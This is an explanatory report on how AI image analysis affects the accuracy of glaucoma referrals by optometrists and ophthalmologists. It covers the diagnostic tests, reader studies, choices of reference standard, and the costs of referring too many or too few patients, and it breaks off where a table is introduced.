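# AI-Assisted Glaucoma Detection and Referral: How AI Support Changes the Accuracy of Optometrists and Ophthalmologists

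## Glaucoma, its tests and who decides on referral

Glaucoma is a group of eye diseases that gradually destroy the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. It is the leading cause of irreversible blindness worldwide, and more than 80 million people have it, according to the systematic review *Retinal Ganglion Cell Degeneration in Glaucoma*. In many countries, an optometrist is the first person able to notice the disease. Optometrists examine eyes in the community and decide whether to send patients to an ophthalmologist, a medical doctor who specialises in the eye. Software that analyses images of the eye can now help both professions with that decision.

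Glaucoma damages the retinal ganglion cells, which are nerve cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Each cell has a long fibre. These fibres run across the retina in a thin sheet called the retinal nerve fibre layer and meet at the optic disc, where they leave the eye as the optic nerve. When the cells and their fibres die, the patient loses sensitivity to light in the part of the visual field that those cells served.

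Most people with glaucoma notice nothing for years. Tribble and Williams (2025), in *Treating dysfunctional one-carbon metabolism in glaucoma*, attribute this partly to the brain, which interprets signals from the retina so that vision seems constant, hiding a slow decline. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues health care guidance in England, asks clinicians in *Glaucoma* (2017, updated 2022) to tell patients that the early disease has no symptoms, that lost sight cannot return, and that most people who have treatment will not go blind. Blindness in one eye is more common. Tribble and Williams cite an estimate that up to 40% of treated patients go blind in at least one eye during their lifetime.

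A large share of glaucoma cases go undiagnosed, but the exact share is unknown. Jan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing glaucoma in primary eye care and the role of Artificial Intelligence*, put it at over 70% worldwide, with regional estimates from 50–60% in Australia and Oceania to 78–94% in Africa. However, their counts for 2020, 52.7 million detected cases and 43.8 million undetected, give a share of 45%.

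### What each test can and cannot find

Eye pressure is the oldest clue to glaucoma. High pressure strains the optic nerve where it leaves the eye, and BMJ Best Practice's *Open-angle glaucoma* lists a pressure above 21 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) as a risk factor. But people differ in how much pressure their nerves tolerate. The review *The role of RGC degeneration in the pathogenesis of glaucoma* notes that some people with high pressure never develop significant damage, while others keep losing sight at normal pressure. In Japan, 72% of glaucoma cases occur at normal pressure, according to *Combining Optical Coherence Tomography and Fundus Photography to Improve Glaucoma Screening* (Watanabe, Hiratsuka and colleagues, 2022). A pressure test could hardly have separated the Japanese eyes with glaucoma in that study, which averaged 14.9 mmHg, from those without, which averaged 14.6 mmHg.

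The cup-to-disc ratio is the height of the cup, the pale hollow at the centre of the optic disc, divided by the height of the disc. A rim of nerve fibres surrounds the cup. As fibres die, the rim thins and the cup grows, so the ratio rises. BMJ Best Practice treats a ratio above 0.5 as a diagnostic sign, but there is no settled cut-off. *Beyond prevalence*, a review of African population studies, found that some researchers used 0.5 and others 0.7. Healthy discs also vary in size. A large disc normally has a large cup, and a small disc can be damaged even when its ratio looks normal.

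A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It records the cup and rim of the optic disc, small haemorrhages on the disc, and dark bands where the nerve fibre layer has thinned. It is quick and cheap to take but flat, so the reader has to infer the depth of the cup from shading and the course of blood vessels. A small pupil or a cloudy lens blurs the picture. In older and short-sighted eyes, the retina often has a mottled "leopard-spotted" look, which makes thinning hard to see even in a sharp photograph.

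Unlike a flat image, optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures depth. The scanner sends light into the eye, measures the reflections from each layer and calculates the thickness of the nerve fibre layer in a few seconds. Software then compares the result with measurements from healthy eyes. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, the layer averaged 98 micrometres in healthy eyes and 79 in eyes with glaucoma. Thinning can also occur with short-sightedness, multiple sclerosis, and Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases, so OCT can raise false alarms.

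Unlike these tests, the visual field test measures what the patient can see. The patient looks straight ahead and presses a button on noticing a light. The machine varies the brightness to find the dimmest light the patient can see at each point, usually across the central 24 to 30 degrees. Mean deviation, in decibels, summarises how far the results fall below normal for the patient's age, and more negative values mean more loss. Patients look away, press when there was no light, miss lights they could have seen, and improve with practice, so one bad result may mean little. NICE therefore suggests repeating the test before referral unless the case is urgent.

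Specialists combine the evidence in different ways. *Prototype master protocol for benchmarking of real‐world follow‐up data in glaucoma* describes the Finnish rule, which requires matching damage in at least two of the nerve fibre layer, the optic disc and the visual field. O’hEineachain reports in *WGA consensus glaucoma definition* that a World Glaucoma Association meeting concluded that changes on OCT can be enough for a diagnosis even when the visual field is intact. A patient could therefore be diagnosed with glaucoma under only one of these rules.

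### Who examines, refers and treats

Optometrists detect most glaucoma. They test sight, examine the eye and, in many countries, have most of the equipment just described. General ophthalmologists diagnose and treat the whole range of eye disease. Glaucoma specialists are ophthalmologists with further training who take the difficult cases and do much of the surgery. There is no systematic screening of the whole population, so detection depends largely on who happens to have an eye examination. Michels, in a 2023 review for American family doctors, found insufficient evidence to recommend such screening for adults in general.

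The roles of optometrists and ophthalmologists vary by country. In England, NICE tells optometrists and other primary eye care professionals to refer a patient who has visible damage to the optic disc, a visual field defect consistent with glaucoma, or an eye pressure of 24 mmHg or more on a contact tonometer, an instrument that touches the eye. A high reading from the common "air puff" tonometer is not enough alone. A consultant ophthalmologist then considers the definitive diagnosis. Other clinicians may diagnose raised eye pressure or suspected glaucoma if they have a specialist qualification, but NICE warns that a licence to prescribe is not enough by itself. In many communities in the United States, optometrists are the only providers of eye care, according to Guideline Central's *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma*.

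Australian optometrists have more freedom to treat glaucoma than they use. About 65% are allowed to prescribe glaucoma drugs, and since 2014 they have been able to do so without a shared-care plan, though an ophthalmologist should see the patient within four months of the start of treatment. Jan, Stafford and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing diagnostic practices and referral pathways for glaucoma*, surveyed 50 Australian optometrists, 47 of whom were trained to treat glaucoma. Forty-six would routinely refer a patient with suspected glaucoma, and only four felt confident enough to diagnose it and start treatment themselves. Part of the reason may be that public insurance pays for only a few visual field tests a year. For patients referred to public hospitals, the median wait for an ophthalmologist reached 400 days in one study cited in the 2024 review by Jan and colleagues.

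Treatment cannot repair the optic nerve. Lowering eye pressure is the only treatment that trials have proved to slow the loss of sight, and it can help even when the pressure was never high. NICE now recommends selective laser trabeculoplasty for most people newly diagnosed with chronic open-angle glaucoma, the common, slow form. The laser treats the eye's drainage tissue to help fluid escape. Drops are for patients who decline the laser, cannot have it, are waiting for it or need further treatment. NICE recommends surgery for people who already have advanced disease, and as an option for those whose pressure stays too high on other treatment. Until 2022, drops were the first treatment in England. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Significant change as NICE guidelines recommend use of laser treatment for glaucoma* attributes the change largely to a trial called LiGHT. Practice elsewhere has been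 slower to change. In an American society's survey, *Primary practice patterns for the initial management*, only about a quarter of the doctors started treatment with the laser.

### How software turns a photograph into advice

Most AI systems that read eye images are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. A digital photograph is a grid of points, each with a set of numbers for its colour. The first layers of the network combine neighbouring points to detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine those results into larger patterns, such as a thin rim or a wide cup. The last layer produces the risk score, a single number usually between 0 and 1.

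The adjustable numbers start out almost random. Developers train the network on photographs that clinicians have labelled, for instance as "glaucoma" or "not glaucoma". A training program compares the network's scores with the labels, changes the adjustable numbers slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network therefore learns to reproduce the labels, including any consistent mistakes in them. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of glaucoma only if about 70% of patients with that score have the disease.

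Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the system advises referral. If it is 0.5, a photograph that scores 0.62 produces "refer". Raising the threshold to 0.7 changes the advice for the same photograph to "do not refer". The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ghaffar, Furtado and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic Decision-Making Variability Between Novice and Expert Optometrists for Glaucoma* that most glaucoma systems from research groups give only a yes-or-no output. A clinician who sees only "refer" cannot tell whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

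Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of both people and software. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test or clinician flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test or clinician does not flag. The counts below are for the average doctor in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, working from photographs alone.

| | Eyes with glaucoma | Healthy eyes |
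|---|---|---|
| Doctor flags the eye | 73 | 72 |
| Doctor does not flag the eye | 59 | 802 |
| Total | 132 | 874 |

Sensitivity here is 73 out of 132, or 55%, and specificity is 802 out of 874, or 92%. Even with that specificity, the doctor flagged about as many healthy eyes (72) as diseased ones (73), because there were so many more healthy eyes. Lowering an AI system's threshold moves eyes from the bottom row to the top in both columns, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising the threshold does the reverse.

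### How much clinicians differ without AI

Those counts come from a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases. Watanabe and colleagues recruited 24 doctors from six Japanese universities: 12 ophthalmologists with an average of 14 years' experience and 12 residents, doctors in specialist training, with an average of three. All judged the same 1,006 eyes of 503 people seen at routine health checks. For each case, they first saw the photographs and recorded a verdict they could not change. They then saw the OCT scan and decided again, and finally saw the rest of an eye examination, apart from the visual field.

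| Sensitivity / specificity | All 24 doctors | Ophthalmologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 55.4% / 91.8% | 55.4% / 94.0% | 55.4% / 89.6% |
| With OCT added | 80.0% / 91.7% | 82.3% / 92.9% | 77.8% / 90.6% |
| With full examination added | 78.4% / 92.7% | 79.8% / 94.0% | 77.1% / 91.3% |

With OCT, the average doctor detected about 106 of the 132 eyes with glaucoma, up from 73, with almost no increase in false alarms. Experience made a smaller difference. From photographs, the ophthalmologists found no more glaucoma than the residents, although they flagged fewer healthy eyes. Experience cannot make up for evidence that a photograph lacks, and software that reads only photographs may have a similar limit.

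The gain from OCT is probably somewhat overestimated. The three glaucoma specialists who decided which eyes had the disease used OCT themselves, so doctors who saw the scan had some of the same evidence. The set also left out blurred images and eyes with other retinal disease, both of which occur in ordinary clinics, and about a fifth of the people in it had glaucoma, compared with roughly 5% of Japanese adults over 40.

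Averages also conceal disagreement between individuals. In their 2025 study, Jan and colleagues asked their 50 optometrists to sort 120 fundus photographs into "certain", "suspect" or "unlikely" for glaucoma, with 30 of the photographs being repeats. They measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

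A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.53 between optometrists and 0.73 between an optometrist's first and second look at the same photograph. If the optometrists had used the three answers equally often, chance agreement would be one third. Two optometrists would then have given the same answer about 69% of the time, and one optometrist would have repeated an earlier answer about 82% of the time.

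Two glaucoma specialists who graded the same photographs were no more consistent, with a kappa that was only "fair" (the paper gives 0.39 in one place and 0.34 in another). Two people are too few to represent a profession, and an earlier study of 197 ophthalmologists at the same institute found a kappa of 0.63 among glaucoma specialists and 0.51 among general ophthalmologists. Kappa also measures only consistency, so graders can agree and still be wrong. Software might improve consistency, since a fixed network gives an identical image the same score every time. Of the 50 optometrists, 42 thought AI analysis of photographs would help them, most often because they expected it to make them more accurate.

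Optometrists assess real patients using their history as well as a photograph. Ghaffar and colleagues interviewed 14 optometrists in Canada, who thought aloud as they worked through the records of four patients. Experts were defined as those with at least four years in practice and more glaucoma patients than the group's average. Without records of earlier visits, the experts matched the clinic's original decision in 7 of 35 evaluations (20%) and the novices in 7 of 69 (10%). With a full history, the experts matched it in 5 of 12 (42%) and the novices in 8 of 21 (38%).

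These rates are low, but the researchers had chosen cases likely to divide opinion, and the clinic's decision was not necessarily correct. Only one of the four patients came with a full history, so that patient may have been an easier case. The expert and novice optometrists differed more clearly in what they looked for. At follow-up visits, the experts considered whether the disease had progressed in 24 of 27 evaluations, while the novices did so in 15 of 55. For confirmed glaucoma, the experts suggested seeing the patient again after an average of 4.1 months, and the novices after 5.3.

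## What counts as a correct referral

Researchers use "accuracy" to describe judgments about whether an eye has glaucoma, whether the patient should see a specialist, and how soon. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others. Someone with a suspicious optic disc may need a specialist to find out that they are healthy, and someone with stable, long-standing glaucoma may not need an urgent appointment.

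To score these answers, researchers need a reference standard, the verdict they treat as the truth. For diagnosis, the quickest standard is the grade that specialists give to the same photograph. A full examination, with eye pressure, OCT and a visual field test, takes longer but gives the specialist much more evidence. For the referral decision, researchers usually convert the diagnosis into "refer" or "do not refer", or ask a panel to decide. *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model*, the protocol of a trial in general vision screening, defines a correct referral as one that matches the verdict of three ophthalmologists. For urgency, researchers have used bands of mean deviation, surgeons' opinions about whether a referral came in time, and any surgery the patient later had.

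Judging a referral by the later diagnosis can be misleading. In *Outcomes of Glaucoma Referrals in Adults Aged 18 to 40 Years*, only 8.2% of the patients evaluated for glaucoma after referral had the disease, so by this measure more than nine in ten of those referrals were mistakes. The paper also considers a rule of referring anyone with at least a 2.5% risk of glaucoma, which would have removed only 28% of the referrals. Under such a rule, it can be right to refer a patient even if 39 out of 40 similar patients do not have glaucoma.

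### Photographs as the standard

Photo grading is popular because a few specialists can grade thousands of images without seeing a patient. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists*, for example, scored both the software and the optometrists against glaucoma specialists' grades. The review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* describes some systems trained on an even simpler target, a cup-to-disc ratio above 0.7 or 0.8. A system could detect such ratios perfectly and still flag many healthy people with large discs.

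In *Evaluation of an offline, artificial intelligence system for referable glaucoma screening*, Rao, Shroff and colleagues (2023) compared one AI system with both photo grades and full examinations, which makes it possible to check the photo grades against the examinations. At an eye hospital in Bangalore, they photographed patients with a smartphone-based camera that runs the AI without an internet connection. Three glaucoma specialists examined the patients and concluded that 111 had glaucoma, 56 were suspects and 76 were neither. The same specialists graded the photographs without access to the examination results. The analysis left out 39 patients whose images failed the software's quality check. Several authors worked for the companies behind the camera and the software.

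The specialists agreed on a photo grade for 229 of the 243 patients. They graded 67 as "likely glaucoma", and the AI flagged all of these. It also flagged 47 others, which count as false positives against the photo grades. On full examination, however, most of those 47 patients (28) had glaucoma. The specialists had graded 18 of the 28 as "suspect" and 10 as "unlikely".

The paper's counts are consistent. Subtracting 28 from 47 leaves 19 false positives, which matches the count from the full examination for all 243 patients. Adding 67 and 28 gives 95 correct detections. The AI detected 104 cases in all, so the other nine must be among the 14 patients without an agreed photo grade.

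The paper's comparison between the AI and the specialists is less fair. Rao and colleagues report that the specialists found 67 of the 111 cases from photographs (60%), while the AI found 104 (94%). But the 111 include patients for whom the specialists had no agreed grade, and the comparison counts these as missed. Between 97 and 102 of the patients with an agreed grade had glaucoma, so the specialists' rate among those patients was 66–69%.

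The specialists were also stricter than the AI. Judging by the counts, all 67 patients they graded as "likely glaucoma" had it, so those grades included no false alarms. If their "suspect" grades also count as flags, they found between 85 and 92 cases and raised between 20 and 27 false alarms. In the same patients, the AI found 95 cases and raised 19 false alarms, so it still did better, but by much less than the gap between 94% and 60% suggests.

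A score based on photo grades therefore measures agreement with the graders, and it can understate or overstate accuracy. In Bangalore, the AI's specificity was 71% against the photo grades and 86% against the full examination, because cases that the AI found and the specialists missed counted as false positives against the photo grades. Its sensitivity was 100% against the photo grades and 94% against the full examination. None of the seven cases that the AI missed had a "likely glaucoma" grade, so they did not count as misses against the photo grades. In a reader study, an optometrist who correctly suspects glaucoma in a photograph that the graders considered normal is likewise marked wrong.

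A full examination is a better standard, though not a perfect one. Specialists can disagree about which combination of damage amounts to glaucoma, as the Finnish and World Glaucoma Association rules illustrate. In Bangalore, the same three people supplied both standards, so any habits of judgement they shared would affect both.

### Whether suspects should count

Patients with suspected glaucoma are harder to classify because they have no confirmed disease, but many need further tests and regular checks. In their main analysis, Rao and colleagues counted suspects as not needing referral. The software has a middle category, "disc suspect", for which it recommends a non-urgent referral. The table shows how the AI's score on the same 243 patients, always measured against the full examination, depends on these choices.

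| Patients who should be flagged | AI outputs that count as a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma only | "Referable" | 104/111 (94%) | 113/132 (86%) |
| Glaucoma and suspects | "Referable" | 119/167 (71%) | 72/76 (95%) |
| Glaucoma and suspects | "Referable" or "disc suspect" | 141/167 (84%) | 54/76 (71%) |

Every row uses the same software, photographs and patients. A company could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 94% or a specificity of 95%, but not both for the same task.

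*Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* (Senthil, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same software, used the broader definition, counting both glaucoma and suspects as needing referral. It reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94% in 213 patients in Hyderabad. The bottom row of the table is the closer comparison, and the earlier results there are clearly worse, although those in the first row are similar. The mix of patients may explain some of the difference, since suspects are hard to classify and made up 15% of the patients in Hyderabad and 23% in Bangalore.

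### Severity as a measure of urgency

Many studies grade severity with the Hodapp-Parrish-Anderson criteria, which rely mainly on mean deviation. Loss of less than 6 decibels is early glaucoma, 6 to 12 is moderate, and more than 12 is advanced or severe. In Hyderabad, the AI detected 20 of 23 early cases (87%), 28 of 31 moderate cases (90%) and 72 of 75 advanced cases (96%). More than half of the patients with glaucoma had advanced disease, so the overall sensitivity would probably be lower in an optometrist's practice, where more of the undetected cases are early.

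Severity bands are easy to apply, and missing an advanced case is worse than missing an early one. But mean deviation averages the whole field, so it can hide severe damage in a small area. *Evaluating Primary Treatment for People with Advanced Glaucoma* (King, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full criteria, which also include the location of the damage. A patient with a mean deviation of −8 dB can have severe glaucoma if a point within the central 5 degrees has no measurable sensitivity, because damage there threatens reading and other detailed vision.

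Mean deviation from one visit also cannot show how fast a patient is losing sight. About 5–10% of treated patients lose more than 1 decibel a year. A patient at −5 decibels who loses 2 decibels a year will pass −12 within four years, while another may stay at −13 for a decade. The first patient may need a specialist sooner, even though the second would be classed as more urgent under the severity bands.

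Surgeons can judge the timing of referrals directly. In *Referral for glaucoma surgery and types of surgery in different European regions* (2026), Martinez-de-la-Casa, Stalmans and colleagues collected specialists' judgements on 300 patients who had glaucoma surgery in 15 European countries. The specialists considered 35% of the referrals timely, 36% later than optimal and 30% late, meaning that little visual function remained. Unlike a single test, this approach takes account of how the disease progressed. However, the specialists made their judgements after the surgery. Every patient had also needed surgery, so the method could identify late referrals but not unnecessary ones.

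### Surgery as a measure of urgency

Another approach is to check whether the patient had glaucoma surgery soon after the visit. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based identification of eyes at risk for glaucoma surgery*, used records from the Wilmer Eye Institute, a specialist centre at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Their definition of surgery covered four procedures that surgeons there use for uncontrolled glaucoma. The most traditional is trabeculectomy, in which the surgeon makes a small covered opening to let fluid drain from the eye. They then trained AI models to use the tests from a single visit to predict surgery within various periods.

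This standard has advantages. Hospitals record the date and type of every operation, so nobody has to grade anything afterwards. The decision to operate also reflects the judgement of a specialist who had examined the patient and had a strong reason to be careful, since at least 2% of patients suffer severe, lasting loss of vision after traditional glaucoma surgery. Eyes that had surgery also tended to have more severe disease. The median mean deviation at the first visit was −15.0 decibels in eyes that had surgery within three months and −3.4 decibels in eyes that did not have surgery.

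The two groups' mean deviations overlap, though. A quarter of the eyes that had surgery between three and six months after the visit had a mean deviation of −5.1 or better, while a quarter of the eyes without surgery in the comparison group were at −6.4 or worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons' preferences, patients' refusals and unusually high surgical risk may affect who has an operation, and that an eye that had surgery would not necessarily have got worse without it.

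Whether a patient has surgery also depends on access to care. *Risk factors for undergoing surgery in patients with newly diagnosed open-angle glaucoma* reports that, in Korean insurance data, 5.3% of patients had surgery within five years of an open-angle glaucoma diagnosis. Surgery was more likely among people with higher incomes and residents of large cities. The American evidence is mixed. *Racial and Gender Disparities for Glaucoma Treatment Rates in Upstate New York* cites two studies in which Black patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, had fewer glaucoma operations than the prevalence of the disease would predict. A third study it cites found higher odds of surgery among Black patients. If poorer patients have fewer operations at the same level of need, their cases will count as less urgent under a standard based on surgery.

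Waiting lists can affect whether a referral counts as correct, even after a surgeon has decided to operate. Agnifili, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical delays between indication and operating room access*, followed the records of 633 patients at four Italian centres. The median wait from decision to operation was 37 days for patients from the north and 85.5 for those from the south, where a quarter of patients waited about 118 days or more. With a three-month cut-off, two patients with the same disease could fall into different categories because of where they live. Disease stage made no significant difference to the wait, but eye pressure did, with patients above 30 mmHg waiting a median of 22 days.

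Surgeons also differ in which operations they perform. In the survey *Young glaucoma specialist practice patterns*, those who had done more trabeculectomies in training also did more later, although only 13 respondents were in the high-volume group. Martinez-de-la-Casa and colleagues found that trabeculectomy made up 63% of glaucoma operations in their eastern European centres and 16% in the western ones, where another 23% were minimally invasive procedures on the eye's natural drainage channel. Wang and colleagues did not count such procedures, because surgeons at their institute often combine them with cataract surgery in patients whose glaucoma is under control.

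The most serious objection is that urgent patients may never have surgery. King and colleagues ran a trial in 27 British hospitals with 453 people who had newly diagnosed advanced glaucoma. All of them needed prompt specialist care, but a computer randomly assigned 227 to early trabeculectomy and 226 to drops, with surgery available later if the drops failed. After five years, surgery had protected the visual field better, with an average mean deviation of −14.3 decibels compared with −16.7 in the drops group, but there was no clear difference in vision-related quality of life. Most British ophthalmologists still start with drops, even in advanced disease, so a patient can need and receive urgent treatment without having an operation on record.

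### How a defensible decision becomes an error

An optometrist sees a patient with an eye pressure of 28 mmHg and a mean deviation of −14 who has never had treatment, and refers the patient urgently. Two weeks later an ophthalmologist prescribes drops, the pressure falls to 15, and the patient does not need surgery that year. The optometrist has followed NICE's guidance and may have saved some of the patient's sight. But if a referral counts as correct only when the patient needs surgery, this one is an over-referral, even though prompt treatment may be the reason surgery was unnecessary.

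*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 87 optometrists. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the patient's record: surgery within three months, surgery in three to twelve months, or no surgery within a year, which was scored as "no referral". A specialist eye institute had already seen all the patients, so for some of them "no referral" made sense only if it meant "no referral for surgery", which is a narrower question than the one optometrists usually face.

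A standard based on surgery can also favour the AI. A model trained on one institute's records learns when that institute's surgeons tend to operate, including any habits that have little to do with the patient's need. An optometrist from elsewhere has had no chance to learn them. If the correct answers also come from that institute's records, the model has an advantage that may disappear in another hospital.

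A panel of specialists could instead judge each decision using only the information the optometrist had. That would remove the influence of waiting lists and later treatment, but it would cost more. Specialists also often disagree, so the researchers would have to decide whether to accept more than one answer for the same patient.

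## The costs of referring too many patients and too few

A clinician who decides only whether to refer a patient can make two errors. Over-referral sends a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and under-referral leaves a patient who needs a specialist without an appointment. If the clinician must also choose how urgent the referral is, six errors are possible.

| What the patient needs | Clinician refers urgently | Clinician refers routinely | Clinician does not refer |
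|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | Correct | Under-referral, one level | Under-referral, two levels |
| Routine referral | Over-referral, one level | Correct | Under-referral, one level |
| No referral | Over-referral, two levels | Over-referral, one level | Correct |

A clinician who puts an urgent patient in the routine hospital queue has therefore still under-referred them. A simple accuracy score weights all six errors equally, although sending an urgent patient home is worse than giving a routine patient an early appointment.

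### Sight lost before and after referral

Many people with glaucoma reach a specialist late. *Determinants for late presentation of glaucoma among adult glaucomatous patients*, a study from Ethiopia, cites estimates that 10–33% of people with glaucoma already had advanced disease at diagnosis. *So let me find my way, whatever it will cost me* cites a study in north-eastern Nigeria in which 76% of glaucoma patients were already blind when they came to hospital. Ophthalmology Times Europe (2026) quotes an estimate that over 40% of British patients have lost vision that earlier diagnosis and treatment could have saved.

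*Measures of multiple deprivation and visual field loss in glaucoma clinics* used the records of 44,956 patients at five hospital clinics in England. Patients from more deprived areas were much more likely to have advanced visual field loss at their first visit. But among the 15,904 patients with follow-up data, those from deprived areas were no more likely to lose sight rapidly once in hospital care. The inequality therefore seems to arise mostly before the first hospital visit.

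Missed referrals explain only some of this, because many people with glaucoma have not had an eye examination at all. Nobody knows how much, since most studies of referrals include only patients who reach the hospital, not those whom optometrists wrongly sent home. Some evidence comes from British filtering schemes, in which optometrists do further tests on people with suspicious results before deciding whether to refer them. An evidence review by the College of Optometrists, the British professional body, cites false-negative rates of 0.8% in Manchester, 3–10% in Carmarthenshire and 15% in a small sample in Huntingdon, where none of the missed patients turned out to have glaucoma or need treatment. All these patients were already suspected of having a problem, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary sight test misses the disease.

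Patients can also lose sight after a correct referral. HSSIB's *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma* (2020), a report from England's health safety investigators, describes a 34-year-old woman who visited a high-street optician in June 2016. The optician asked for an urgent referral the same day. In July, a community ophthalmologist found advanced damage and also asked the hospital to see her urgently. The hospital's target for urgent patients was six weeks, but it gave her an appointment 14 weeks later. The following January, it planned to see her again in two months, but took nearly eight. By the time she had laser treatment in February 2018, the delays totalled 11 months and her consultant had registered her as severely sight impaired. Because her vision was already poor, the hospital could not establish how much sight she had lost because of the delays. Her consultant believed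 that prompt treatment would have stopped the disease getting worse.

Foot and MacEwen (2017), in *Surveillance of sight loss due to delay in ophthalmic treatment or review*, tried to count patients whose sight had deteriorated because the health service saw or treated them late. For a year from March 2015, they asked senior ophthalmologists across the United Kingdom to report these patients. A case counted if the patient had lost at least three lines on an eye chart or 3 decibels of visual field. Of the 169 confirmed cases, 42% were patients with glaucoma. The median delay was 22 weeks beyond the planned date. Among the 46 patients with comparable field tests, the median loss was 7 decibels, which is more than the width of the "moderate" severity band.

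Foot and MacEwen estimated that there were 15–22 cases a month, including those that doctors did not report. This figure covers all eye diseases, although it is sometimes used in discussions of glaucoma. About four in five of the delays were late follow-up appointments and 7% were lost referrals, so most of these patients were already in the hospital's care.

Later reports suggest that the problem has continued. *Surgical capacity in ophthalmology* cites 551 reports by English clinicians, from 2019 to 2023, of patients who lost sight because of delayed appointments, including 219 cases of moderate or severe harm. In *Patient safety in eye care*, an analysis of incident reports from England and Wales, 71% of the glaucoma reports about delayed care involved severe loss of vision. This figure overstates the risk from a delay, because staff are more likely to report delays that did harm. Sharma,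 Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping vision loss of patients in a glaucoma backlog*, found a significant deterioration in patients' sight when appointments were delayed after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *New study on deterioration of sight caused by delay in review* (2023) announced a repeat of the national count, starting in November of that year.

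### Referrals that find no disease

Over-referral is easier to measure than under-referral because the hospital sees the patient and records the result. Carmichael, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of optometrists' referral accuracy and contributing factors*, found 11 mostly British studies of optometrists' glaucoma referrals. In these studies, hospitals discharged between 16.7% and 48% of patients at the first visit. The College of Optometrists puts the false-positive rate for referrals at 20–65%.

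Much of the variation comes from definitions. The largest glaucoma study in Carmichael and colleagues' review followed 2,506 British referrals made between 1994 and 2004:

| Diagnosis at the first hospital visit | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed glaucoma | 511 | 20% |
| Suspected glaucoma | 125 | 5% |
| Raised eye pressure without glaucoma | 747 | 30% |
| None of these | 1,123 | 45% |

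Of these referrals, 80% were wrong if only confirmed glaucoma justifies a referral, and 45% were wrong if suspected disease and raised eye pressure count too. The second figure is fairer to the optometrists because NICE now tells them to refer people for raised eye pressure alone.

Discharge is also an imperfect measure. At a private hospital in Ireland, doctors classed 67% of referred patients as normal but discharged only 35% at the first visit. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that private consultants have more freedom to bring patients back. The doctors may also have wanted to repeat the tests, since one examination often cannot rule out glaucoma.

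Experience seems to reduce unnecessary referrals. In a study of 366 referrals for all eye conditions, which Carmichael and colleagues also review, the proportion of false positives fell by 6.2% for each year since the optometrist had registered. Less experienced optometrists may be more cautious, which is reasonable when they are unsure and have less equipment than the hospital.

Repeating a doubtful test before referral also helps. In 2006, a new contract in Scotland enabled optometrists to do this. Researchers compared six months before the change with the same six months a year later. Referrals fell from 183 to 120, while the number of patients with definite glaucoma rose from 33 to 38. The numbers are small and other things may have changed between the two periods, but there is no sign that referring fewer people led optometrists to find fewer cases. In Bexley, south London, repeat tests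 made referral unnecessary for 76% of patients with suspected glaucoma or raised eye pressure and saved 62% of the cost, according to the Association of Optometrists' *The truth about false positive referrals*.

False alarms are also a burden on patients. Davey, Harley and Elliott (2013), in *Levels of State and Trait Anxiety in Patients Referred to Ophthalmology*, gave a standard anxiety questionnaire to 322 people referred to a hospital in Bradford by a doctor or optometrist, and to 80 people who had an eye examination but were not referred. On a scale from 20 to 80, current anxiety averaged 35.6 in the referred group and 32.0 in the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in their general tendency to be anxious.

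The difference is modest, and referral may not be the only cause, because the referred patients answered in a hospital waiting room and the others at home. Only 17% of the patients contacted returned a usable questionnaire. The group also included people with all kinds of eye disease, so the result is not specific to false alarms or to glaucoma. Davey and colleagues did not measure whether the anxiety went away once a doctor told patients their eyes were healthy.

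### How needless appointments delay other patients

Glaucoma accounts for 20–25% of outpatient activity in British hospital eye services, according to the College of Optometrists, and most patients with the disease need check-ups for life. When a clinic is full, referring a healthy person takes an appointment away from a patient with glaucoma.

English rules made this worse. HSSIB found that hospitals had a target to treat newly referred patients within 18 weeks but no equally binding target for follow-up appointments. Hospitals also received less money for a follow-up than for a first appointment. They therefore had two reasons to see new patients first, even though many of these were healthy and patients waiting for follow-up were at greater risk of avoidable sight loss. This could explain why late follow-up was so common in Foot and MacEwen's cases.

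In its response to the investigation, the Royal College of Ophthalmologists agreed that inappropriate referrals had worsened the shortage of appointments, and said every ophthalmology department in the country had the same severe problem. The shortage also exists because there are too few ophthalmologists, and HSSIB found that some cautious hospital doctors, especially temporary staff, trainees and those who were not glaucoma specialists, brought patients back more often than necessary.

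It is hard to say how much sight is lost because of over-referral, because neither HSSIB nor Foot and MacEwen counted the patients who would have kept their sight if fewer healthy people had been in the queue. *A comparative study of glaucoma referrals in Southeast Scotland* provides some indirect evidence. The average wait from referral to clinic fell from 86 days before the new contract to 66 days after it. But the study compared two six-year periods, so other changes to the service may have contributed.

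### Why most referrals can be false alarms

Glaucoma is uncommon enough that even a good test will flag many healthy people. Suppose 10,000 people take a test and 200 of them (2%) have glaucoma. With a sensitivity of 78%, the test flags 156 of the 200 and misses 44. With a specificity of 95%, it wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 people without the disease. Only 156 of the 646 people flagged have glaucoma, so the positive predictive value is 24%.

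The table compares this with a slightly less accurate test and with the same test in a group where the disease is three times as common.

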